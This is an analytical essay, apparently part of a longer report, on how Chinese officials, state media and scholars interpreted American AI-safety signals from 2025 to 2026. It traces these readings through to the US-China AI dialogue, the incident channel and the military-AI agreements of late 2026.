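The Action Plan is the hardest to interpret because some parts would demand much more of the government than others. As a list of recommendations, it commits the government to little more than a speech would. Following through on the executive orders about data centres and exports would cost a great deal, but a careful government that wanted economic leadership might do that too. The proposals on danger would be more revealing if the government paid for them. Even compulsory DNA screening would be imperfect evidence, though, because it would burden biology laboratories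 and hardly slow AI companies, so a government that was reckless about AI could adopt it without giving up any of its lead.

If the government delayed a leading American model because it had failed a safety test, it would give up some of the speed that a reckless government values most. The plan proposes nothing like this. The export controls of 2026 came closer, since they restricted products that American companies wanted to sell. But a government might also impose export controls to keep its best technology from a rival, and Beijing would find it hard to tell that motive from concern about safety.

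## How did Chinese officials and specialists read the signals of 2025?

An AFP reporter raised Vance's speech with China's Foreign Ministry the next day, at a briefing in Beijing on 12 February 2025. The reporter said that Vance had accused "authoritarian regimes" of using AI to control their citizens and of subsidising cheap technology for export, and that the United States had not signed the summit statement. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), Guo replied that China takes "the safety and security of AI seriously", supports innovation by its companies and wants AI to be open source and easier for other countries to use. He then objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference" and "overstretching the concept of national security".

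Guo did not name the United States in this answer or accuse it of neglecting AI safety. The reporter had not asked about safety, so Guo may have raised it to suggest a contrast with Vance. Diplomatic restraint does not explain very well why he avoided direct criticism, because at the same briefing he said that American tariffs severely violated World Trade Organization rules and that American missiles in the Philippines were disrupting regional peace.

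Guo had already made the same objection twice before Vance's speech. On 14 January, while Biden was still president, he answered a question about new American controls on AI exports by complaining that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). The Cuban news agency Prensa Latina's *China highlights AI progress, rejects politicization of the sector* (2025) reports that he rejected the politicisation of AI on 10 February, the day before the speech, while discussing DeepSeek's new model. His answer on 12 February therefore tells us little about what the ministry had learned from the speech.

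Chinese state media were no more direct about safety. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reported Guo's answer and added a comment from Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who said that hegemony was still the main barrier to the advancement of AI. Shen's complaint that American dominance holds AI back is nearly the opposite of a complaint that America is rushing ahead with it. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) led with an offer from Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, President Xi's representative in Paris, to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements".

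### Fu Ying and the Chinese visitors in Paris

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She spoke at an event around the summit on 10 February, before Vance did, so her remarks were not a reply to him. They show how a well-connected Chinese specialist already saw America's role in AI safety.

Fu Ying said that most people in China think about AI risk on two levels, according to CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI* (2025). One is harm from current uses of AI, and the other is danger from the development of the technology itself, including AGI. She called "geopolitical interference" a third level of concern, and blamed "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" for poisoning the atmosphere. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and former Google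 head Eric Schmidt at a 2019 meeting in Beijing that if countries remained at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

Fu gave Washington much of the blame for making catastrophe more likely, but she attributed this to American hostility to China rather than carelessness. By her argument, a United States that tested every model thoroughly would still be making AI more dangerous if it refused to work with China.

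Fu came closer to alleging carelessness when she defended open-source models. On the same panel, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, worried that criminals could misuse such models. Fu argued that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses, and Bengio conceded that problems are easier to spot in an open model. In the English version of her remarks, she said the complete opacity of "some large companies' models" was more concerning. The Chinese version, CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), refers to large companies "of some countries", which probably meant the United States. She was criticizing how companies build and hide their models, though, not Washington's attitude to risk.

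Accounts of the mood differ. The Chinese version describes the panel discussion as serious but with some humour. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, drawing on a BBC report, calls the exchange "testy" and says Fu thanked Bengio for a "very, very long" report that she had not finished reading.

Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some of the Chinese visitors, according to a participant in several side events who wrote about them for the site Geopolitechs. The visitors had assumed that America and the European Union agreed about governing AI safety. Some speculated that China could now work more closely with Europe, but most doubted it because the ideological and policy differences were so deep. The writer does not report anyone concluding that America had become dangerous.

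Some visitors also expected the debate about AI safety to cool. They thought the public and politicians would not act until scientists had stronger evidence that "existential risks" were imminent or already occurring. They were making a forecast about the whole field, and Vance's speech was only one reason for it.

The same writer reports that the Chinese delegation thought Washington had long tried to isolate China from the governance of AI. The writer says that Biden's network of safety institutes had effectively created a "regulatory framework that excludes China", and expected the overall direction to change little under Trump. Someone who believed this would not have seen the US AI Safety Institute as proof that America was careful, and would have had little reason to feel less safe when Lutnick renamed it. This is one person's account of conversations with mostly unnamed people, so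 it can't show how many Chinese officials or experts thought this way.

### What specialists made of American policy

The Action Plan gave specialists more to write about than the other two signals. In a September 2025 article, Xiao described it as putting technological progress ahead of precaution. But Xiao's examples of the Biden-era rules that Trump wanted to remove were diversity requirements and environmental rules for data centres. Xiao did not mention that Biden had made developers report on dangerous models, or that Trump's plan proposed testing whether models could help with weapons. Readers would have learned that Washington preferred speed to precaution, but not which precautions against catastrophe it had dropped or kept.

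Xiao attributes the policy mostly to who had power in Washington. Xiao describes the "tech right" as a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who want free markets and few regulations and dislike "woke culture". Xiao lists its allies in and around the government, including David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, and Peter Thiel, a founder of the data company Palantir and an advocate of military AI. If Xiao is right, American policy could change when these people leave or fall out with Trump. A rival who accepted this explanation would have less reason to expect American disregard for precaution to last.

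Han Liqun, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large Beijing think tank, wrote about the same people in August. The English-language site China-US Focus summarised his article as saying that technology and capital had moved from lobbying Washington to "reshaping it". Han presented this as a challenge to the structure of US political power.

Other authors on the site were more concerned with American power abroad. In June, Tang Xinhua of Tsinghua wrote that the United States was "moving aggressively to solidify its technological dominance" and that this was the main logic of its attempt to reshape the global order. In July, Zhang Monan of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges criticised Washington for seeing too much danger where China was involved, complaining that it equated flows of AI data with national security risks and so made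 China a "presumptive problem".

Scholars writing in Chinese for other specialists described the same rivalry as long-running. In *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0"), Zhu and Ling (2025) argued that America had tried to suppress China's advanced technology under Trump, Biden, and then Trump again. They doubted that it could keep this up, because its allies lacked the motivation to help and China was catching up. In *应对竞争性多极世界*, Zhao and Qiu (2025) studied how Trump's foreign policy deals with a "competitive multipolar world" and found that his administration was still containing China in AI while seeking strategic stability with it.

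These authors hold some version of the containment reading, in which American statements about AI, whether alarming or dismissive, are moves to hold China back. People who take this view see the same purpose behind Biden's warnings and Vance's mockery, so the change from one to the other matters less to them than it did to Europeans. They also learn very little from either about how likely Americans think a catastrophe is.

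### An accusation about safety

*从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), a Chinese article from Fudan, comes much closer to calling America reckless. Cai and Wang (2026) argue that the three administrations before Trump's second term treated AI as a tool and alternated between promoting and regulating it. They say Biden gave preventing risk as much weight as development, whereas Trump now treats AI as part of national power and as a display of his own power.

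Near the end, Cai and Wang write that Trump speeds up the development and use of AI without setting a "safety bottom line" (*anquan dixian*), because he believes that more advanced technology means more power. They think he cares more about securing his power than about making the technology safe. They say that companies race one another and neglect safety, and that the risks of misuse and loss of control rise. A reader could easily go on from this argument to call America reckless, but Cai and Wang don't quite do so themselves, since they don't say how likely a disaster is or claim that Trump knows the odds.

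American conduct in 2026 seems to have persuaded Cai and Wang more than American words in 2025. They cite reports that the Pentagon had used its own AI platform to deploy more than 100,000 AI agents. They also describe a dispute in March 2026, in which Anthropic objected to the military using its products for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in response. They mention Vance's speech only for its promises that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and America the preferred partner, and ignore what he said about safety. Their article is good evidence that some Chinese specialists hold something close to the recklessness reading, but it does little to show that the speech produced it.

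Cai and Wang also discuss a fact that seems to count against their argument. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find software weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack, the administration was reported to be considering a government review of new models. A government with no safety bottom line would presumably not consider one. Cai and Wang reply that Trump removes rules when a technology adds to his power and imposes limits when it threatens his power. They could be right, but if the pursuit of power explains both deregulation and regulation, neither can disprove it.

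Cai and Wang also briefly survey earlier Chinese research. One study compared American policy texts and found that they became more confrontational under Trump and paid less attention to governance. Others examined the influence of the tech right, the place of AI in national security, and the loosening of regulation. Xiao, Han and Tang also chose most of these subjects.

### China's own association for AI safety

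On 11 February, the day Vance spoke, China's new counterpart to the Western safety institutes, usually called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English, hosted an official side event in Paris. Experts from around the world attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a notice from the Tsinghua institute that helped to organise the event. The timing could suggest that Beijing was claiming the subject of AI safety just as Washington abandoned it.

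The association's history rules out most of that story. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, trace the idea to the creation of the British and American AI safety institutes in late 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several panellists were enthusiastic about founding a Chinese one. The next month, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. In September 2024, before Trump won the election, Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Fu Ying told her audience on 10 February 2025 that China had already set up the network with government support.

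Earlier Western institutes seem to have influenced the Chinese founders far more than anything Trump or Vance did. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese experts saw a way to join an international discussion and adapted the idea to Chinese politics. Their network brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to pick one over the others. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the American and British institutes, it does not appear to test models itself, although some of its members do.

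Some of the people behind the association fear a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth. The Geopolitechs writer was more sceptical, calling the association a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. The association's existence therefore doesn't show that Chinese leaders took catastrophe more seriously than American ones did.

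### The governance plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, three days after the White House released its own AI plan. According to *Reading between the lines*, a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Li set out 13 elements of multilateral and bilateral cooperation. Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

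The American and Chinese plans have different subjects. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, notes that the Chinese plan is only two or three pages long and concerns global governance, while China's strategy for competing is in other documents. In the plan, China promises to share its AI technology and experience and to work with other nations on environmental rules and safety guardrails. It also supports a leading role for the United Nations and for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets technical standards. Comparing only these two documents would exaggerate how much more cooperative China is, because the Chinese plan was written for foreigners and the American plan mainly told American agencies what to do.

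Commentators disagreed about whether China had timed its plan as a reply. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council wrote that it was "no coincidence" that the announcements came so close together, while Mok wrote that the timing "may be coincidental".

The two dates alone can't settle this, because both governments could have anticipated them. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the Paris summit statement in February had already named the 2025 Shanghai conference as a milestone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, noted that Trump's order of 23 January gave his officials 180 days to produce their plan. That period ended on about 22 July, so people in Beijing could have worked out that the American plan would appear shortly before or during the conference.

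Most of the Chinese message was older than both plans. Beijing launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Kenton Thibaut, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's collection, described the July plan as part of a strategy that China had pursued for years. On 6 February 2025, five days before Vance's speech, the newspaper China Daily published an article by Liang Zheng, a governance specialist at Tsinghua. According to a Tsinghua summary of the article, *中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* ("China is shaping the mechanisms of AI governance") (Liang, 2025), he argued that AI needed a coordinated global framework and that China offered a more open and fair way to build one.

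Chinese officials are very unlikely to have written and approved 13 points in three days. They may have adjusted Li's speech after reading the American plan, or prepared months earlier to look generous beside a plan they expected to be about dominance. Only drafts or the memories of the people involved could show which. The earlier documents show that China would probably have presented a plan of this kind in Shanghai even if Washington had published nothing.

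American policy probably made the Chinese offer more attractive. Mok thought China wanted to "take over the void left by the Americans", and Iria Puyosa, writing for the Atlantic Council, expected developing countries to see the American plan as confrontational. Both work for American institutions and were interpreting Chinese strategy from outside. Specialists in mainland China tended to make the point by praising China. In August, Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University wrote that the country was steering AI toward a "more balanced, secure and inclusive" path, according to China-US Focus's summary.

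### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". CISS's preview of the Paris summit, *法国人工智能行动峰会前瞻* (2025), uses it for both the "international security" that the centre studies and the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley. The South China Morning Post published Fu's remarks as "Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference", and the Chinese title given in Fu (2025), *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰*, also uses *anquan*. English translators have to choose how to render it. In the Foreign Ministry's English transcript, Guo speaks of taking AI "safety and security" seriously, but the headline summary of Nukta's news report on the same briefing, *China says opposes 'politicizing' technology after Vance's AI warning*, says the ministry stressed "AI security".

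Lutnick's renaming is hard to translate because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CISS's Chinese version of Fu's remarks renders "AI Safety Institute" as *rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo*, literally "artificial intelligence *anquan* research institute". Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name but promised that AI would still meet "national security standards", and "national security" in Chinese is *guojia anquan*. The distinction he drew in English is therefore lost in Chinese, where he seems to remove *anquan* from the institute's name and then promise to protect it.

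A Chinese reader who saw only the new name could think that America had given up on protection of every kind, which is more alarming than what Lutnick said. One who read the whole statement could conclude that Washington cares about *anquan* only when it is national, and therefore when it can be used against China, which supports the containment reading. The British renaming, by contrast, could go unnoticed in translation, even though British ministers took trouble to explain it, because "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" can have exactly the same Chinese name.

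This may have caused little confusion, though the extent is unknown. Specialists on American policy read English, and the renaming does not seem to have interested them much. Xiao described Trump's AI policy at length without mentioning it, as did Cai and Wang. In the same year that Lutnick deleted "safety" from the institute's name, *国家安全导向下的科研治理转型* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an article on how national security was changing research policy, described American science as moving from "open collaboration" to being "led by *anquan*". The latter phrase referred to budget cuts, political vetting and restrictions on foreign partners.

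Chinese promises about *anquan* are just as broad. Singer and colleagues explain that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess *anquan*, mainly to keep models from producing politically sensitive content. When the party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* in July 2024, the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Guo may have been thinking of pathogens and loss of control when he said that China takes AI safety and security seriously, but he could have said the same thing if he meant only censorship.

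### Which readings are common?

The table sorts these texts by their conclusions about America. Several authors appear more than once, because someone can believe both that investors have captured Washington and that Washington wants to hold China back.

| Reading | What the author concludes | Who holds it | How common in these texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemony and containment | America wants to dominate AI and hold China back | Guo, Shen, Fu, Tang, Zhang Monan, Zhu and Ling, Zhao and Qiu, Cai and Wang | Most common, in official and scholarly texts |
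| Domestic politics | Investors, ideology or Trump's personal aims drive the policy | Xiao, Han, Cai and Wang | Fairly common among scholars |
| Opportunity for China | China can gain partners or influence over the rules | Some of the visitors to Paris; implied by Wang and Zhang Xueyu | Less common, and usually indirect |
| Recklessness | America accepts grave danger in order to be first | Cai and Wang come close; Xiao's remark about precaution points that way | Rare, and clearest in 2026 |

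The table shows only the readings that were easy to find, not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Many of the authors wrote in English and knew Americans would read them.

Even so, Chinese scholars can criticise the United States at little risk to themselves, so the rarity of the recklessness reading in 2025 suggests that few of them took the speech or the plan as proof that America would gamble with catastrophe. Most wrote about chips, investment and American dominance instead, though Cai and Wang came close to the recklessness reading in 2026.

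Officials had more reason to keep such a belief quiet. The government was promoting DeepSeek and wanted AI to revive economic growth, and a spokesman who accused America of racing carelessly would have invited questions about how carefully Chinese companies test their models. Accusing America of "hegemony" carries no such risk, and it appeals to the developing countries whose support China wants. Guo gave the ministry's public position on 12 February, and China's leaders could have approved it whether they were alarmed by Vance or thought he was merely flattering investors.

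## Does Beijing believe American warnings more than American dismissals?

The three American signals of 2025 all played down AI safety, so Chinese reactions to them can't show whether Beijing would have believed a warning more readily. September 2026 offers a better test because it included both a warning and a dismissal within three days. The head of an American AI company called for a slowdown because of the dangers, and the American president called such fears a hoax.

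### Three days in September

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September that proposed slowing the development of frontier AI to give people more time to manage its risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed it, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei also wanted the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports to China and crack down on Chinese laboratories that he accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). He told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, adds that he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

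Trump rejected the idea almost immediately. He said that "very negative forces" were describing scenarios that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Chen dates the remark to 13 September and The Straits Times to 14 September, perhaps because of the time difference between Washington and Asia. Mint reported that Trump called Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, on 14 September and told him that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

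Trump had now gone further than Vance, Lutnick or the Action Plan. They had rejected regulation or the word "safety", but none of them had denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. Trump explicitly denied that humans could lose control of AI, though not that someone could use it to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Chen reports that he also spoke of putting "guardrails" in place.

Beijing's first official response came on 14 September. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. According to Mint, he was answering a question about calls to slow down frontier AI and about the claim that a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world. The reporter combined fear of AI with fear of China, and Guo did not specify which he considered fearmongering. If he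 meant only the fear of China, he was not playing down the danger of AI.

An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times had already called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aims were to "curb China's AI development", preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

### What the Chinese critics objected to

The editorial's suspicion had some basis, because Amodei had asked for chip controls in the same essay. Even a Chinese reader who believed all his warnings would have noticed that his plan required China to stay behind. But the newspaper ignored a good deal when it presented the safety argument as a disguise, since a person can sincerely fear AI and also want his own country to lead.

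The editorial argued that leaving China out of global AI innovation would significantly increase the "risks of loss of control". The writers may have borrowed this phrase from their opponents for effect, but Global Times still presented loss of control to its readers as a risk. It did so on about the same day that Trump told Huang it was a hoax.

Other Chinese commentators were more dismissive. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes Chinese media coverage that treated the warnings as a ploy by American companies to keep their lead. Amodei's call to slow down his own industry is more credible if it went against his interest, as it appears to have done. Under the "fear marketing" theory it did not, because a slowdown that kept Anthropic ahead and its Chinese competitors short of chips might suit the company. Vance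 made a similar argument when he warned about incumbents.

Another reason for Chinese disbelief, according to NDTV, is that the Communist Party has such a firm hold on technology that many people in China find the dangers hard to imagine. They expect the authorities would switch off a rogue AI system, cut the internet connection and detain whoever was responsible. This confidence comes from experience of the Chinese state, including its pandemic lockdowns, and probably has little to do with what Americans say. It would be less justified if the rogue system were running on servers in another country.

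People who think the warnings are marketing have no reason to consider Trump reckless, because they agree with him that the danger is exaggerated. Mint and NDTV noticed that the Chinese response resembled Trump's. Trump told Huang that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, and that "could also be China". Global Times, by contrast, thought the warnings were meant to hold China back.

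Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, made nearly the opposite criticism of Washington. He told Chen, who was writing for Global Times, that American policymakers worried that China would catch up if they slowed down or regulated more. As a result, he said, they were focusing more on containing China, while "safety, governance and long-term risks are in danger of being pushed aside". He warned that a winner-takes-all approach could leave the major powers without basic safeguards.

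Xin's argument comes closer to the recklessness reading than most of what Chinese specialists wrote in 2025. He described a government neglecting a danger because it wants to win. But he did not say that the Americans knew the danger was great and accepted it, and he treated the neglect as a side effect of containment. He spoke on 14 September, Beijing time, so probably before Trump used the word "hoax". A state newspaper published his interview in English, and it could choose the experts and quotations that suited it.

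Within days, Global Times criticised Amodei for wanting to slow down and published an expert's criticism of Washington for refusing to. The two criticisms are fairly consistent, because the Chinese critics objected mainly to the goal of keeping the United States ahead of China. Amodei and Trump shared that goal, though they disagreed about the danger of AI.

This makes September a weaker test than the dates suggest. The warning and the dismissal both came with a demand that America keep its lead, so Chinese hostility to each could be a response to the demand. Amodei also runs a company, while Trump runs the government whose intentions Beijing has to judge. An American warning without a demand at China's expense would be a better test. One candidate is the essay that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published on 22 November about the risk that humanity would lose control of superintelligence.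 The summary of the essay in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mentions no demand about China. If Chinese state media called the essay a Cold War tactic too, that would be much stronger evidence that they discount every American warning.

### Beijing's own worries

Chinese leaders began to speak about loss of control before Amodei published his essay. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026. *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, describes the speech as his first in-person appearance at the conference and one of his most significant public statements on AI.

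Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, noticed that Xi used a new term in the speech, "loss of control" (*shikong*). Chinese policy documents had long included the goal of making AI "controllable" (*kekong*), a term that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In January Xi had used the idea of losing control at a meeting of the party leadership about future technologies in general, but the speech was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI.

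Arcesati thought Xi might not have meant what AI safety researchers mean. They worry mainly about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intended. Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which might reflect a concern about flaws in the models. But the day before, the party's leading theory journal had published an essay with a broader idea of human control that included protecting human judgment and power. A leader could want this kind of control without ever having considered that a model might deceive its operators.

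Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, attributed the change to China's own progress. When Chinese models lagged behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and regulated how people used them. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she wrote in DigiChina, Beijing speaks more readily about safety, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address concerns that other countries share. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". If she is right about the cause, American statements had little influence on it.

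In September China's cyberspace regulator published an updated AI safety governance framework. According to Mint, the regulator warned that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out at scale, and stressed the need to watch whether AI might develop beyond human expectations and control. NDTV reports that the regulator also echoed fears in Silicon Valley about AI systems that improve themselves. Chinese officials were therefore writing about some of the same dangers that Chinese media were calling a sales pitch.

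The release of Anthropic's Mythos model caused concern in Beijing, according to NDTV. Chinese officials also warned about rogue AI agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code. Developers must already register their models and get approval before releasing them.

Even so, Chinese law does not require anyone to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons. Concordia, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. If the government were very worried about engineered pathogens, it could easily add such a test to its existing approval process. The fact that it hasn't counts against the idea that it fears every kind of catastrophe. It seems most worried about cyberattacks and systems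 that escape control, both of which also threaten the state's hold on the internet.

### How the dialogue began

The two governments agreed to talk about AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, four months before the September argument, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first exchange took place in New York when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks, a meeting that the Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) dates to 20 September. Four days later a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI and said it had been part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

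Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said on 25 September that the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council said the next day that they had agreed "on the establishment of" a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which would meet "in November 2026", and on the same kind of channel.

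The American and Chinese texts match on substance, which is good evidence of a real agreement, but they use different terms for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese text kept "AI". By 28 September China was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to a headline in The Express Tribune (2026).

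Trump agreed to a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents less than two weeks after calling fears of AI a hoax. This gave anyone in Beijing who had taken the remark literally reason to doubt it. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at the time of the summit he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump's decision to sign it is hard to reconcile with a belief that there was nothing to control. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it offers Beijing little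 reassurance that the companies will keep their promise.

The Chinese side seems to have wanted to discuss loss of control in some detail at the next meeting. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the agenda in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two governments planned to discuss specific problems in November.

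The account proposed that the two sides first agree on definitions, such as which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. It argued that without reports nobody could build a record of cases and learn how the risks were changing. It also wanted China to take a full part in discussions of AI and other countries to have a voice, which is an older Chinese demand. The account would have had little reason to ask for deadlines and penalties if it thought loss of control was an American invention, but a social media post does not commit the government to accepting either.

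Bessent described similar plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. The September texts had not mentioned testing before release. The speech was a considerable change in official American language from the July 2025 Action Plan, which had offered no cooperation with China on any AI danger.

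### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly, hour-long meeting at which the two men held hands and briefly hugged.

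In his address to the summit, Trump combined a warning with a dismissal. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone "control or stifle" the technology. He also called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully (The Daily Jagran, 2026), but he did not explain what those elements were. This position is much closer to Vance's in Paris than to the hoax remark.

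After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be positive. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Yuyuan Tantian had wanted the two governments to settle definitions first.

Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He was repeating the broad idea of control from his July speech, and the account includes no specific proposal.

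The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese listener could easily have taken this as another American using AI danger as a reason to hold China back.

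According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version is broader because it covers all major military operations, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

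### Announcements and actions

Most of what the two governments agreed was still only an announcement in late November 2026.

| Undertaking | American account | Chinese account | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | "Established", to meet again by November | Agreed, to meet again in November | One exchange in September, another planned for 27 November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed; for prompt warnings of serious incidents | Agreed | No public rules on staffing or on what follows an alert |
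| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent "expects" it | Absent from the September text | None announced |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | A general call for human control | No written text |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may still have known whom to call in an emergency, such as an American AI agent breaking into a Chinese bank.

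The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had confirmed a second meeting of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. This doesn't show that the meeting took place or produced anything. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, still described the next round as upcoming in an article for the Chinese news site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He proposed that it discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

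Other groups that the two governments had promised to support were further along, but those groups already existed. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and talks about encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. The Board of Trade is a closer comparison because it is new. The White House said in September that the board had begun operating, but China's Commerce Ministry dated its first meeting to 13 November, Ng reports. American officials can evidently say they have "established" a group weeks before it meets.

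### Distrust of American words, or fear of AI?

If Beijing discounts whatever Americans say about AI risk, that would fit most of what Chinese officials and state media said in September, but it would not explain why Beijing agreed to talk. A government that merely distrusted American warnings could have ignored them. Discounting would also fit the containment reading that was common in 2025. Guo made similar complaints about American hostility whether the Americans were dismissive, as Vance was, or alarmed, as Amodei was.

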